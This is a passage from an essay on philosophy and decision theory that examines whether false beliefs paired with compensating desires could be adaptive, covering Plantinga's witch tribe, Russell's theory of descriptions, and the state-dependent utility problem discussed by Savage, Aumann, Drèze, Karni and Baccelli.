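B(s) = B(t) implies R(s) = R(t).

Situations that call for different acts must not produce the same belief. Random errors break this rule, because the hominid will believe there is a rabbit ahead when he meets a tiger one day and a side of beef another. The hominid who sees every tiger as a rabbit also breaks it if he sees real rabbits correctly. He will run from both, and a commenter on Law's draft noted that where rabbits are common and tigers rare, the missed meals could harm him more than the tigers would. If he saw tigers as rabbits and rabbits as tigers, he could run from tigers and chase rabbits without losing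 anything.

Errors of this last kind, which swap things around but keep them distinct, can be harmless even with ordinary desires. Boudry and Vlerick mention a contrived example, an agent whose internal compass is exactly reversed. If there is water five miles to the south, he believes it is to the north, sets off in the direction he takes for north, and finds it. All his beliefs about north and south are false, yet he never gets lost on his own, though he would misdirect anyone with a normal compass. A uniform error about position can cancel in the same way. Law reports that he tried and failed to imagine a useful faculty that got shapes right and locations wrong. A commenter suggested spearfishing, in which water makes a fish appear to be where it is not. If the fisherman misjudged the position of his own arm by the same amount, his spear would still hit the fish.

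Even the counter-inductive hominid's beliefs are informative to anyone who knows to reverse them. He could use that information himself if he had a second bad habit, pursuing every aim by the means he thinks will defeat it. He would eat to stay alive because he thinks eating is fatal, and he would hunt to get food because he thinks hunting brings none. But that habit is a fault in how he chooses, not a desire.

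Law argues that evolution is unlikely to produce harmless faculties of this sort, even if they are possible. The most obvious way to evolve a faculty that systematically misplaces objects is to evolve one that places them correctly, then add a step that shifts their perceived locations, along with new desires to match. The first stage already produces adaptive behavior, so the second would bring no benefit. This argument is plausible for errors that need extra machinery, but it does not apply to errors that come from a simpler or less demanding faculty, such as one that treats every loud noise as a sign of danger.

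### What the thirsty man believes

In cases like the reversed compass, the agent's beliefs may not be false. Boudry and Vlerick compare such cases to a pocket calculator on which someone has switched the labels of the 3 and 4 keys. The key that used to represent 3 still does, because of how it connects to the rest of the device. By the same reasoning, a state of mind that sends a man south whenever he wants water may be the belief that there is water to the south.

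Law (2012) bases a separate argument on this idea in *Plantinga’s Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*. Law argues that what a belief is about is conceptually linked to the behavior it goes with, so natural selection can favor true beliefs even if their content does not cause anything. In Law's example, a desperately thirsty man in a dry region walks five miles south to the only water he can reach. The belief that combines with his thirst to make him do this is much more likely to be that there is water to the south than that there is water to the north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia.

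McNabb (2015), in *Defeating Naturalism*, defends Plantinga against the thirsty man example by giving the man different beliefs. The man now thinks that a jealous demigod has cursed all living creatures, so that their mouths shrivel and the life drains out of them. He also thinks that a kinder demigod has provided a magic potion that flows out of the ground, and he walks five miles south to drink some. He survives even though his beliefs about his condition and about what he is drinking are false.

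He is right, though, about where the potion is and about needing it. McNabb anticipates this objection and gives two answers. First, the man might believe "magic potion is over there" without also believing "something is over there", so he would hold the false belief but not the true one that follows from it. Second, McNabb concedes that survival may require some true beliefs but argues that many others could still be false.

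On the first answer, the man has few true beliefs, but he still has accurate information about direction and distance, whether or not he ever thinks that something is there. Unlike Law's hominid, he expects drinking from the spring to help again if it has helped before.

Miller (2014), in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, argues that a conceptual link favoring true beliefs is no more likely than an opposite link favoring false ones, so if any such links exist, the chance that they favor truth is at most one half. He also thinks it more likely than not that there are none, which brings the overall chance of links that favor truth to at most a quarter. But the thirsty man gives us reason to think that the two kinds of link are not equally likely. Miller adds that a great many false systems of belief about tigers could produce the same behavior. That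 is true of a single encounter, but as many may not produce the same behavior once the believer also has to hunt, find water and look after his children.

### Errors that make no difference

Nunley wrote his defense of Plantinga before Law's article, and the opponents he answers include Fales. He takes Fales to demand a rule for producing false beliefs that meets three conditions. First, the beliefs must lead to appropriate behavior on one occasion. Second, they must still do so on other occasions, when combined with other false beliefs. Third, if the rule relies on self-destructive desires, the origin of those desires must have a Darwinian explanation.

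Nunley thinks Plantinga has already met all three conditions with his idea of a creature that has ordinary desires but believes everything around it is a witch. The third condition no longer applies, because the creature has no wish to die or to pet tigers. This answers Freddy much better than another story about Paul would, but it abandons the kind of example Plantinga started with. The creature has to tell tigers from rabbits, remember where the river is and expect the future to resemble the past. Its mistake is harmless because it affects none of these abilities.

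A desire to die or to pet tigers is unlikely to make up for a faculty that errs at random, confuses things that call for different acts, or reasons backward about what leads to what. Errors can persist through any number of situations if they merely relabel things or concern subjects that never affect what anyone should do.

McNabb's second answer relies on errors about such subjects. He imagines a Paul who attacks the tiger so that his family can escape. This Paul believes that he has free will and a moral duty to his family, and that the world consists of separate objects. McNabb supposes that all three beliefs are false. They still help to produce the attack, just as they would if they were true. Changing the tiger or the terrain would not reveal that they are false.

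Philosophers dispute whether scientific theories are equally out of reach. Lemos argues that science and mathematics extend the principles of reasoning that helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, so the reliability of those principles carries over. Two other critics of Plantinga, William Talbott and Michael Levin, appeal instead to the way inquirers correct their errors. Nunley replies to them that a horse may perceive and remember accurately, and may correct its mistakes, without being equipped for science or philosophy. Law's hominid gives Lemos some support, since a creature that could not learn about antelope from experience could not learn from experiments either. But learning from experience is only part of what a scientist does, and a hunter can find antelope without having any beliefs about what they are made of.

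## A tribe that believes everything is a witch

Plantinga answers the objection that false beliefs would not keep producing adaptive behavior by luck by imagining a tribe whose members make the same mistake about everything. In the 2002 version that Lemos quotes, they believe that God created everything except himself. They think of each thing around them as a creature, or created thing, and can refer to it only by a description such as "the tiger creature approaching me". In Internet Infidels' *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), Plantinga describes a tribe that takes everything for a witch and believes things like "this witch is good to eat". He argues that if there are no witches and no creator, all of both tribes' beliefs are false. Yet they can flee tigers and pick ripe fruit as well as anyone, provided they attribute the right properties to the right "witches" or "creatures".

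Plantinga introduces the creature example by noting that some naturalists, including E. O. Wilson and Michael Ruse, consider belief in God false but adaptive. But ordinary religious belief differs from the tribe's. A farmer who thinks God made bulls also thinks that the bull in his field is dangerous, and he would still think so if he lost his faith. The tribe has no beliefs that are independent of its theory in this way, because it can refer to things only as witches.

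### Why all the beliefs are false

Plantinga relies on an analysis of phrases like "the so-and-so" by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. On this analysis, "The tallest man in Boston is wise" means that there is exactly one tallest man in Boston and he is wise. If a tiger-witch is something that is both a tiger and a witch, then "The tiger-witch approaching is dangerous" combines three claims:

1. At least one tiger-witch is approaching.
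2. At most one tiger-witch is approaching.
3. Any tiger-witch that is approaching is dangerous.

In logical notation, with T for "is a tiger", W for "is a witch", A for "is approaching" and D for "is dangerous", the belief is

∃x(Tx ∧ Wx ∧ Ax ∧ ∀y((Ty ∧ Wy ∧ Ay) → y = x) ∧ Dx).

This means that something is a tiger, a witch and approaching, that nothing else is all three, and that this thing is dangerous. A statement whose parts are joined by "and" is true only if every part is true. If there are no witches, the first part is false, so the whole belief is false, even if the tiger is real and the tribe sees it clearly. The same is true of any belief whose subject is a description that includes "witch".

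The wording of the tribe's beliefs matters because someone who points at a fruit and thinks "this witch is good to eat" has arguably picked out the fruit by pointing and thought something true about it. The creature version avoids this problem because its tribe refers to things only by description. Some philosophers reject Russell's analysis and hold that a sentence about "the tiger-witch" is neither true nor false if no tiger-witch exists. Their view would hardly weaken Plantinga's argument, which requires only that the tribe's beliefs are not mostly true.

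### Ordinary desires

Unlike the Paul who hopes a tiger will eat him, the members of this tribe want to live, eat well and raise their children. These desires do not offset their false belief, so the two are not a compensating pair. But the tribe's behavior is adaptive only if its members don't care whether things are witches. A villager who was terrified of witches and believed that bread was one might starve.

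The expected-utility formula shows why the error is otherwise harmless. Let W* be the claim that everything is a witch. A member of the tribe is certain of W*, so for any outcome o,

P(o and W*) = P(o).

Suppose she also values each outcome with witches exactly as much as a neighbor who has never heard of witches values the same outcome without them. If the two agree about everything else, every act has the same expected utility for both, unless its result depends on whether there are witches. They will therefore flee, hunt and cook alike even in situations none of their ancestors met, whereas Paul's stories had to be adjusted for each new situation.

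The tribe can also reason. Nunley calls the switch from "tiger" to "tiger-creature" a "creaturely transform", and it can be applied to whole arguments. Replacing every "something" in a valid argument with "some witch" and every "everything" with "every witch" keeps the argument valid as long as there is at least one witch, which the tribe never doubts. From "the tiger-witch approaching is hungry" and "every hungry tiger-witch is dangerous", its members conclude that the tiger-witch approaching is dangerous. Their reasoning parallels that of people with true beliefs and leads to the same acts, unlike Freddy's beliefs about his rock, which led him to dance in front of a warthog. Law's objection to unreliable faculties doesn't apply to the tribe either, because its members still learn from experience and tell one thing from another.

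### An error that does no work

One can object that the tribe succeeds because of what it gets right. According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated*, the philosopher William Ramsey argues that accurate beliefs best explain a creature's success in finding food and avoiding predators. He compares these beliefs to maps that show where things are, how they are moving and what they are like. The tribe's beliefs are accurate in all these respects, though it wrongly believes that everything is a witch. If its members believed instead that everything is conscious, as Plantinga also imagines, they could go on hunting just as before, but they could not if they confused tigers with rabbits.

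Plantinga can agree with all of this. Selection can't remove an error that makes no difference. He counts a faculty as reliable only if most of the beliefs it produces are true, and a belief with one false part is false, even if only its other parts affect behavior.

By that standard, though, anyone's beliefs can be made false. A navigator could add "and the Moon is hollow" to every belief she has about tides, winds and harbors. Those beliefs would then all be false, but she would still bring the ship into harbor, so the proportion of her beliefs that are true is a poor measure of what she knows about the sea.

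### True conclusions from false beliefs

Russell's analysis also supplies an objection to Plantinga. The tribe's belief that something is a tiger, a witch, approaching and dangerous entails that something dangerous is approaching, which is true. A tribe that draws inferences should end up with many true beliefs.

The tribe need not end up with mostly true beliefs. There are 15 claims of the form "something is …" that use one or more of the words "tiger", "witch", "approaching" and "dangerous". The eight that include "witch" are false, and the other seven are true. With "witch" and n words that correctly describe the animal, there are 2ⁿ − 1 true claims and 2ⁿ false ones, so the false claims always outnumber the true ones by one. Plantinga suggests that about three in four of a reliable faculty's beliefs must be true, and a tribe that drew all these conclusions would fall short. But its seven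 true beliefs would include everything it needed to know about the tiger.

Plantinga's stipulation prevents the tribe from holding even those seven. He supposes that *all* its beliefs are about the so-and-so creature, with a description as the subject. The true conclusion still follows, but nobody in the tribe draws it. McNabb similarly let the thirsty man believe that magic potion was over there without believing that something was. It is odd that people who can combine ideas so freely cannot drop one of them. The best defense is that the tribe has no word for "something" that does not mean "some witch", so its closest approximation to the true conclusion is "some dangerous witch is approaching", which is false.

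The stipulation also serves a purpose when the tribe generalizes or thinks about what is absent. In standard logic, a statement about every tiger-witch is true if none exist, because there are no counterexamples.

| What a member of the tribe might believe | If there are no witches |
|---|---|
| The tiger-witch approaching is dangerous | False |
| Something dangerous is approaching | True if a tiger is coming |
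| Every tiger-witch is dangerous | True |
| Every tiger-witch is harmless | True |
| There is no tiger-witch in the cave | True, even with a tiger inside |
| The cave-witch ahead contains no tiger-witch | False, even if the cave is empty |

Someone who walks into an occupied cave because she believes there is no tiger-witch in it dies, even though her belief is true because witches don't exist. Someone who checks an empty cave, forms the last belief in the table and walks in is safe, even though her belief is false. Plantinga can keep all the tribe's beliefs false by requiring sentences like the last one in the table and by replacing "every tiger-witch is dangerous" with something like "the tiger-witch species is dangerous". The tribe is therefore coherent, but only if its members never use several of the most common forms of human thought.

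### Do people think in descriptions?

Nunley, who defends Plantinga's larger argument, doubts that people often refer to things in the tribe's way. He reports that Ramsey makes more of this point. Ramsey suspects Plantinga of assuming that a deep misconception about a subject makes all or most of one's beliefs about it false. Ramsey responds with the view that what a concept refers to depends partly on the things in the thinker's surroundings that it comes from, not only on how the thinker would describe them. People who thought whales were fish still had true beliefs about whales, such as that they are large. Likewise, a tribe whose idea of tigers comes from tigers can have the true belief that tigers are dangerous, even if it also believes they are witches.

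According to Nunley, Plantinga gives two answers. First, he needs only a possible tribe that uses descriptions, whether or not people do. Second, the error can be in the property the tribe attributes to the tree. In Nunley's example, a tribe might use "solid" to mean something like "resisting in the way that witches bring about". Then "that tree is solid" is false even if "that tree" refers to the tree.

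Nunley also claims, mistakenly, that no belief could be false if surroundings fixed the meaning of both subjects and properties. A man who sees a stump at dusk and thinks "that is a bear" has a false belief, even if his idea of bears comes from real bears. So Ramsey can extend his view to properties and still allow for error. The tribe's word "solid" might refer to ordinary solidity, about which the tribe also has a false theory.

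Lemos objects that our early ancestors would not have thought like the tribe. They were concerned with danger, food, mates and children, and their beliefs were probably more like "That's dangerous" or "That's food". Someone can think "That's dangerous" without having any view about whether the thing has a creator. Lemos thinks that identifying something as a creature of God takes more sophisticated thought than they were capable of. By the time anyone could think that way, selection would already have produced reliable ways of recognizing danger and food.

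Plantinga could again place the error in the property and suppose that the ancestors' word for "dangerous" meant "likely to do harm by witchcraft". But someone who can think that must already have an idea of harm, and so could think "that will harm me". Nobody can check what early hominids thought, but it is more plausible that the simpler thought came first. Plantinga can still answer that his tribe is possible, which shows that adaptive behavior does not *guarantee* true beliefs, but not that such a tribe is likely. Fitelson and Sober's question of which variants actually existed applies to the tribe as much as to Paul.

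### Could they really mean "witch"?

All of this assumes that the tribe's beliefs are about witches. Plantinga sometimes writes as if a belief with almost any content could go with any behavior. In *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (Internet Infidels, 2007), he replies to the philosopher Paul Draper by imagining a creature that shares a bathtub with an alligator. The creature might believe that the alligator is a mermaid, or that it is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. Plantinga says such a belief need not harm the creature if its nerves send its muscles the right signals and it jumps out. He says it needs accurate "indicators", like the structures that let a frog track a fly, but these need not involve beliefs, and the content of its beliefs "could be anything at all".

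The mango case is hard to accept if, as Plantinga grants Draper for the sake of argument, beliefs cause behavior through their content. A belief that one is enjoying mangoes under a tree gives someone with ordinary desires no reason to leap up. Law uses the example of a thirsty man who walks five miles south to water to show how behavior limits what a belief's content can be. Law illustrates the idea with a points system in which a state of mind has a certain content if it scores at least 30. A state with one property worth 20 points and another worth 15 qualifies with 35, but a third property that subtracts 12 brings it down to 23. Some of these properties are tendencies to produce certain behavior. A state that sends a thirsty man south would earn many points toward being the belief that there is water to the south, though no single property determines its content.

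Boudry and Vlerick call the opposite view "arbitrary content labelling". On their calculator with swapped keys, a user who adds the key marked 3 to itself gets 8 and soon realizes the label is wrong. In their view, a belief's content is likewise not a label that we can attach to just any brain state. Law presents his conceptual links only as plausible, and Plantinga can deny that they exist, but Plantinga then needs another explanation of why a state that reliably sends thirsty people to water should be about mangoes.

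This argument rules out wild errors about where the water is, but it less obviously rules out the tribe's belief that everything is a witch. The tribe's behavior supports translating their words as "tiger", "approaching" and "dangerous". But if its members applied the word "witch" to everything and never did or said anything because of it, a translator would have no reason to prefer "witch" to "thing", and "thing" would make their beliefs true. To be mistaken about witches, they must connect the word with something more, such as spells or curses. They might then leave food out for the tree-witches, and losing that food would harm them in a lean year.

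The creature tribe avoids this difficulty more easily. Its members understand making things because they make pots and spears, and they can extend the idea to tigers and trees. Their belief might come up only in stories around the fire. An anthropologist could still discover it by asking who made the tigers, since the right answer is one of the few things that depend on whether there is a creator. Natural selection could not act for or against the belief unless the tribe's survival somehow depended on the answer.

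### What the tribe knows

The errors that survive every change of situation are the ones whose correction wouldn't change what anyone should do to stay alive. The tribe's members could stop believing in witches and go on avoiding tigers exactly as before, but Freddy would have to rethink what he did with his rock if someone convinced him it was heavy.

Whether the tribe *knows* that the tiger is dangerous is a harder question, because nobody can know something false. Suppose first that its members can think "something dangerous is approaching". They infer this truth from a false belief, but they are not right by luck. Their evidence is the sight of a tiger and the memory of what tigers do, and it would support the same conclusion if nobody had ever thought of witches. This matters because many philosophers deny that a belief is knowledge if it is true only by luck, as often happens when someone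 reasons from a false premise.

Under Plantinga's full stipulation, the tribe cannot think the true conclusion and so has no knowledge of this kind. It still has the information about tigers, fruit and rivers that practical knowledge gives other people, and it can use that information in new situations. But its success cannot support its theory of what these things are or where they came from. Naturalism and belief in God are theories of that sort, so success at escaping tigers is not evidence for either.

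## A decision maker whose outcomes matter more in some states

The tribe's belief in witches was harmless because none of its members' choices depended on it. The chance of a tiger attack does affect what a hominid should do, so a hominid who misjudges it needs unusual desires to make up for the error. Cleo, who underrated the chance of rain, had such a desire about getting wet, but it didn't help her decide whether to water her seedlings. Decision theorists have a method that also covers the seedlings. For almost any mistaken set of probabilities, it gives desires that lead the mistaken person to the same choices as a well-informed person with ordinary desires.

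### The exchange

Two hominids, Dora and Emil, each meet a tiger that is either hungry or tame. For Dora, running away has a utility of +10 if the tiger is hungry and −5 if it is tame, because then she tires herself out for nothing. Both figures are relative to staying where she is, which counts as 0 in either state. She puts the probability that the tiger is hungry at 0.8, so her expected utility for fleeing is

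0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7,

and she runs. Emil thinks the probability is only 0.1. With Dora's utilities he would get −3.5 for fleeing and stay, but his utilities are +80 and −1.11, so he gets

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × (−1.11) = 7,

and runs too. If 0.8 is the correct probability, Emil has a compensating pair.

His utilities come from a formula. Let p(s) be the probability that one agent gives to state s, and let u(o, s) be the utility of outcome o in that state. Take any other probabilities q(s) that are positive in the same states, and define a new utility

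v(o, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(o, s).

If A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s, then

Σ q(s) × v(A(s), s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(A(s), s) = Σ p(s) × u(A(s), s).

The q's cancel, so every expected utility stays the same. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) gives this derivation for agents whose original utilities do not depend on the state. Emil's multipliers are 0.8/0.1 = 8 if the tiger is hungry and 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 if it is tame, so his utility is state-dependent.

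The derivation holds for any act A, so Dora and Emil agree about every act whose result depends on the tiger's hunger.

| Act | Dora: hungry | Dora: tame | Emil: hungry | Emil: tame | Expected utility for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee | 10 | −5 | 80 | −1.11 | 7 |
| Climb a tree | 6 | −1 | 48 | −0.22 | 4.6 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw a stone at the tiger | −20 | 3 | −160 | 0.67 | −15.4 |

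The recipe fails if Emil is *certain* that the tiger is tame. He then gives the hungry state a probability of zero, and zero times any multiplier is still zero.

Emil's desires are odd in a different way from those of the Paul who hopes a tiger will eat him. Within each state, Emil ranks outcomes as Dora does. But relative to Dora, everything matters 36 times as much to him when the tiger is hungry as when it is tame (8 divided by 2/9), including things that have nothing to do with tigers. If Dora enjoys a handful of berries equally in either state, Emil must enjoy it 36 times as much when the tiger is hungry. An unusually strong fear of being eaten would not have this effect, and it would leave him in Cleo's position as soon as he faced a different decision.

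### Evidence they share

One might expect Emil's mistake to show once he learns more about the tiger. Suppose that the tiger walks past a deer without looking at it, and that both hominids think 5 percent of hungry tigers would do this and 80 percent of tame ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, Dora's probability that the tiger is hungry falls from 0.8 to

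(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and Emil's falls from 0.1 to about 0.007. Fleeing now has an expected utility of −2 for Dora and about −0.55 for Emil, so both stay.

They will go on agreeing as long as they share likelihoods, meaning they agree on how probable each piece of evidence is in each state. Bayes' rule multiplies p(s) and q(s) by the same likelihood, so the q's cancel as before. It then divides each agent's results by a number that is the same for all acts, which cannot change how the agent ranks them. Dora started at odds of 4 to 1 that the tiger was hungry and Emil at 1 to 9, and her odds remain 36 times his however much evidence they share. Dora flees when her odds are better than 1 to 2 and Emil when his are better than 1 to 72, so any shared evidence that leads one of them to flee leads the other to flee too.

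This works only when the error distorts the odds by a constant factor. If Cleo halved every chance of rain, the factor would be 3 when the true chance is 50 percent and 6 when it is 80 percent. She could match Ann in one decision, such as whether to take an umbrella, but no fixed set of multipliers would make her match Ann in every decision, whatever the true chance of rain.

### A chance they both accept

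Now suppose that an elder whom they both trust has counted the tigers in this valley and found that one in five is hungry. Dora and Emil drop their earlier opinions and put the probability at 0.2. Fleeing is then worth

- 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 to Dora, who stays,
- 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (−1.11) ≈ 15 to Emil, who runs.

Dora also had a probability of 0.2 after she saw the tiger ignore the deer, and Emil still acted as she did. That evidence left him almost certain that the tiger was tame, because it only adjusted his existing belief. The elder's count replaces that belief, so his exaggerated utilities no longer offset an error.

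Varying the situation therefore helps an observer only if the variation sets the agent's belief regardless of what the agent believed at first. More tigers, more acts and more clues like the one the deer provides do not distinguish Dora from Emil, but long experience might. If both began with an open mind about how common hungry tigers are, and each watched several hundred, they would end up with similar estimates whatever their first guesses. (The result about shared evidence does not apply here, because people who start with different beliefs about how common hungry tigers are disagree about what a record of other tigers implies about this one.) Emil would then run from tigers that Dora sensibly ignores, and if Dora's utilities track survival and reproduction, natural selection would disfavor him.

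We could make Emil's choices match Dora's both before and after the elder spoke by changing his desires again. He would have to care far more about hungry tigers than Dora does when he is guessing the chance, and no more than she does when he knows it. Such a person is hard to imagine, but anyone who takes the elder's test to reveal Emil's desires is assuming that those desires do not depend on how he got his probabilities.

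### Aumann's letter to Savage

Leonard Savage, a statistician, wanted to derive a person's probabilities from her choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that if her preferences obey certain axioms, they fit a single probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and scale. This result is compatible with the exchange formula because the uniqueness holds only among utility functions that give each outcome the same utility in every state, and Emil's does not.

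The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this restriction in a letter, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Aumann's example was a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) calls him Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon, which gives his wife a reason to want his opinion of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out what he believes by offering him bets on whether she will survive.

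Suppose Mr. Smith thinks she is as likely to live as to die, and that any sum of money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and winning $100 if she dies. A theorist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way solves 50p = 100(1 − p), where p is the probability he assigns to her living, and concludes that he thinks she has a two-thirds chance of living.

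Some husbands whose utilities depend on the state do violate Savage's axioms. Baccelli describes one who would become more cautious about money if his wife died, and another who would turn ascetic and prefer less money to more. The cautious husband violates one axiom because his bets imply different orders of likelihood depending on the size of the stakes. The ascetic violates another because he reverses his ranking of outcomes from one state to the other. But the husband who would merely enjoy everything half as much obeys all the axioms. So does one who would be so devastated that money no longer mattered to him, and his bets make him look certain that his wife will live.

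Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes. Mr. Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he can value these differently without any state-dependence. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, find the same problem in an example from Savage's own book, about a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Savage's proof needs an act that produces a six-egg omelet in every state, including the one in which the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that for problems with finitely many acts and outcomes, two outcomes available in every state are enough. This removes the need for the impossible omelet, but a theorist still has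 to assume that the difference in value between those two outcomes is the same in every state.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### Two currencies

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that assuming state-independence can itself yield more than one set of probabilities, depending on what is assumed to have constant value. A simplified version of their example uses two currencies, francs and crowns. Tomorrow a franc will buy either one crown (state A) or two crowns (state B). An investor values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between a franc in A and a franc in B. A theorist who assumes that a franc is worth the same to her in both states infers that she considers the states equally likely.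 But a franc in B is worth two crowns, so she is also indifferent between one crown in A and two crowns in B. A theorist who assumes that a crown is worth the same to her in both states therefore infers that she considers A twice as likely as B.

Both theorists correctly predict all the investor's choices, and both give her utilities that do not depend on the state. The exchange rate differs between the states, so they cannot both be right about what is constant, and her choices are not evidence for one over the other. Unlike the theorist who overlooked Mr. Smith's grief, neither has overlooked anything about the investor.

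If one drops the assumption, almost any probabilities can fit the same choices. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a later paper on combining expert opinions, Schervish and his coauthors call this an "extreme underdetermination" of both probability and utility. In their account, only states with zero probability constrain the possible pairs. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that the constraint is weaker still, because someone who gives a state zero probability chooses the same way as someone who doesn't care what happens in it. In an earlier example of Baccelli's, a political expert thinks a candidate will win but dreads it so much that money would mean nothing to her afterward. She will never pay to bet on him, just like someone who is sure he will lose.

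Baccelli also finds an asymmetry between beliefs and desires. In any state that the agent's choices show she takes seriously, the exchange formula preserves the order of her preferences, the relative sizes of her utility differences, and her willingness to take risks. An observer of all Emil's choices could therefore learn a great deal about what he wants when the tiger is hungry and what he wants when it is tame, but not which of the two he expects. This holds only if the observer already knows what each act leads to in each state and that Emil agrees. Plantinga's Pauls disagree with everyone about what running will achieve, so their desires are much harder to infer.

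### Drèze, Karni and the search for more evidence

In 1961, Drèze proposed observing people who can influence which state occurs, because he saw that their influence is informative. Economists call such cases moral hazard and usually try to avoid them, because people may change the outcome to their advantage. For example, an archer offered $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose.

Suppose Dora can throw the tiger some meat at no cost to herself, which lowers her probability that it is hungry from 0.8 to 0.2. Emil's multipliers of 8 and 2/9 let him match her choices about an unfed tiger. To match her choices about a fed one as well, he would need a probability of 0.2/8 = 0.025 for "hungry" and 0.8/(2/9) = 3.6 for "tame", which is impossible. No other unequal multipliers work either. If x and y are the amounts by which he divides Dora's probabilities for the two states, his own probabilities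 add up to 1 in both cases only if

0.8/x + 0.2/y = 1 and 0.2/x + 0.8/y = 1,

and the only solution is x = y = 1. Unlike the elder's test, this one does not require anyone to tell Emil what to believe.

In the 2019 paper, Baccelli proves a general version under four assumptions. The agent must have at least as many independent ways of shifting the probabilities as there are states, no state may become impossible, and exerting influence must be equally burdensome whichever way she does it. Her utilities must also not depend on which act she chose. If Emil cared differently about hungry tigers after feeding them, his behavior could match Dora's again. Drèze's approach also doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who can't affect how the operation goes.

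The economist Edi Karni and his coauthors ask for imagined preferences instead. As Baccelli explains it, in the theory of Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), the agent ranks lotteries with stated probabilities over combinations of a state and a prize. Suppose Mr. Smith imagines that the operation has an even chance of success, and he is indifferent between getting $50 only if it succeeds and getting $100 only if it fails. Because the probabilities are stated, his own opinion of his wife's chances plays no part, so his indifference shows that money is worth half as much to him if she dies. In his real bets he is also indifferent between $50 if the operation succeeds and $100 if it fails, so the theorist can work out that he considers her chances even.

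This is the elder's count done in the imagination, and it has a similar weakness. Mr. Smith must be able to set his own opinion aside, and the desires he has while imagining must match those behind his real bets. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, relied on a single hypothetical probability distribution. Karni and Philippe Mongin later showed in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) that this does not guarantee a unique answer. If Mr. Smith secretly used odds other than the stated ones, offsetting utilities could hide it. Karni and Schmeidler's proposed system does guarantee a unique answer, because he must also compare lotteries with different stated chances. But nobody could offer him some of those comparisons as real choices. For example, he might prefer "$100 and the operation has succeeded"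 to "nothing and the operation has failed", but he could never be given a choice between the two.

Tsakas looks for a side question whose answer doesn't matter to the agent. In his example, a woman's husband is paralyzed but may recover. He has a 50 percent chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. Her bets on his recovery are an unreliable guide to her beliefs because she would enjoy money more if he were well. But once his health is settled, she presumably does not care which treatment he had, so her bets about the treatment should reflect her beliefs. Suppose those bets imply that she thinks there is a 60 percent chance he got the drug if he recovers and a 40 percent chance if he doesn't. These figures fit the known 50 percent only if she thinks he is as likely to recover as not, and Bayes' rule then gives a 40 percent chance of recovery on the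 placebo. Tsakas still needs an assumption about her desires, but it is much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk.

All of these methods add something to ordinary bets about the state, but those bets can be more informative when the agent does not maximize expected utility. In one model of caution, the agent considers several probability functions and judges each act by the one least favorable to it. Her probabilities then vary from act to act, much as Dora's do when she feeds the tiger, and Baccelli shows that this variation can identify them. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise finds that departures from expected utility often let us identify beliefs and utilities uniquely. But as Baccelli acknowledges, numbers obtained this way may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs.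 It is also odd that beliefs are hardest to identify in agents who follow the standard theory of rational choice.

### Is there a fact about what Emil believes?

Baccelli remarks that philosophers rarely discuss the problem in detail, so most of those who have taken a position on its implications are decision theorists. Tsakas divides them roughly into two groups. Those who design ways of eliciting beliefs assume that the agent has an actual belief, which the method may or may not recover. Those who work on axioms tend to treat probability as a parameter in a model of the agent's choices and aren't much concerned with whether it corresponds to anything in her mind.

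On the view that beliefs are real, the exchange formula is a fact about measurement. Baccelli relies on this view in discussing Mr. Smith, first stipulating what Mr. Smith believes and then asking whether his bets reveal it. According to Baccelli, the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks that choices cannot provide a foundation for such beliefs, so we have to take them as basic and rely on what people say. Drèze instead ties subjective probability to behavior, holding that an event's probability is precisely defined only where the agent can choose it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane come close to the view that the problem concerns more than measurement, since they find it hard to justify treating probabilities as meaningful apart from utilities. Nehring (2016) doubts that representation theorems bear on the mind at all, because they redescribe behavior compactly, and formal inference from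 behavior alone cannot establish anything beyond behavior.

The case of Dora and Emil favors the view that the beliefs are real, at least for agents like them. They make the same choices about the unfed tiger but different choices when the elder reports a count, so their dispositions differ. Even a superficialist, who identifies beliefs with patterns of dispositions, can therefore say that Emil expects the tiger to be tame and Dora doesn't. If Emil's desires also changed with the source of his information, he would always choose as Dora does, and a superficialist who counted only choices could no longer say this.

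The difference between Dora and Emil doesn't matter for some purposes. Dora's probability of 0.8 times her utility of 10 is 8, and so is Emil's 0.1 times 80. Some theorists propose to measure only such products, which are enough to predict what either of them will do about an unfed tiger. But Mrs. Smith, who is deciding whether to have the operation, wants to know what a surgeon thinks of her chances, and a number that combines his opinion with his grief is of little use to her.

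## The cautious animal: exaggerated danger or unequal costs

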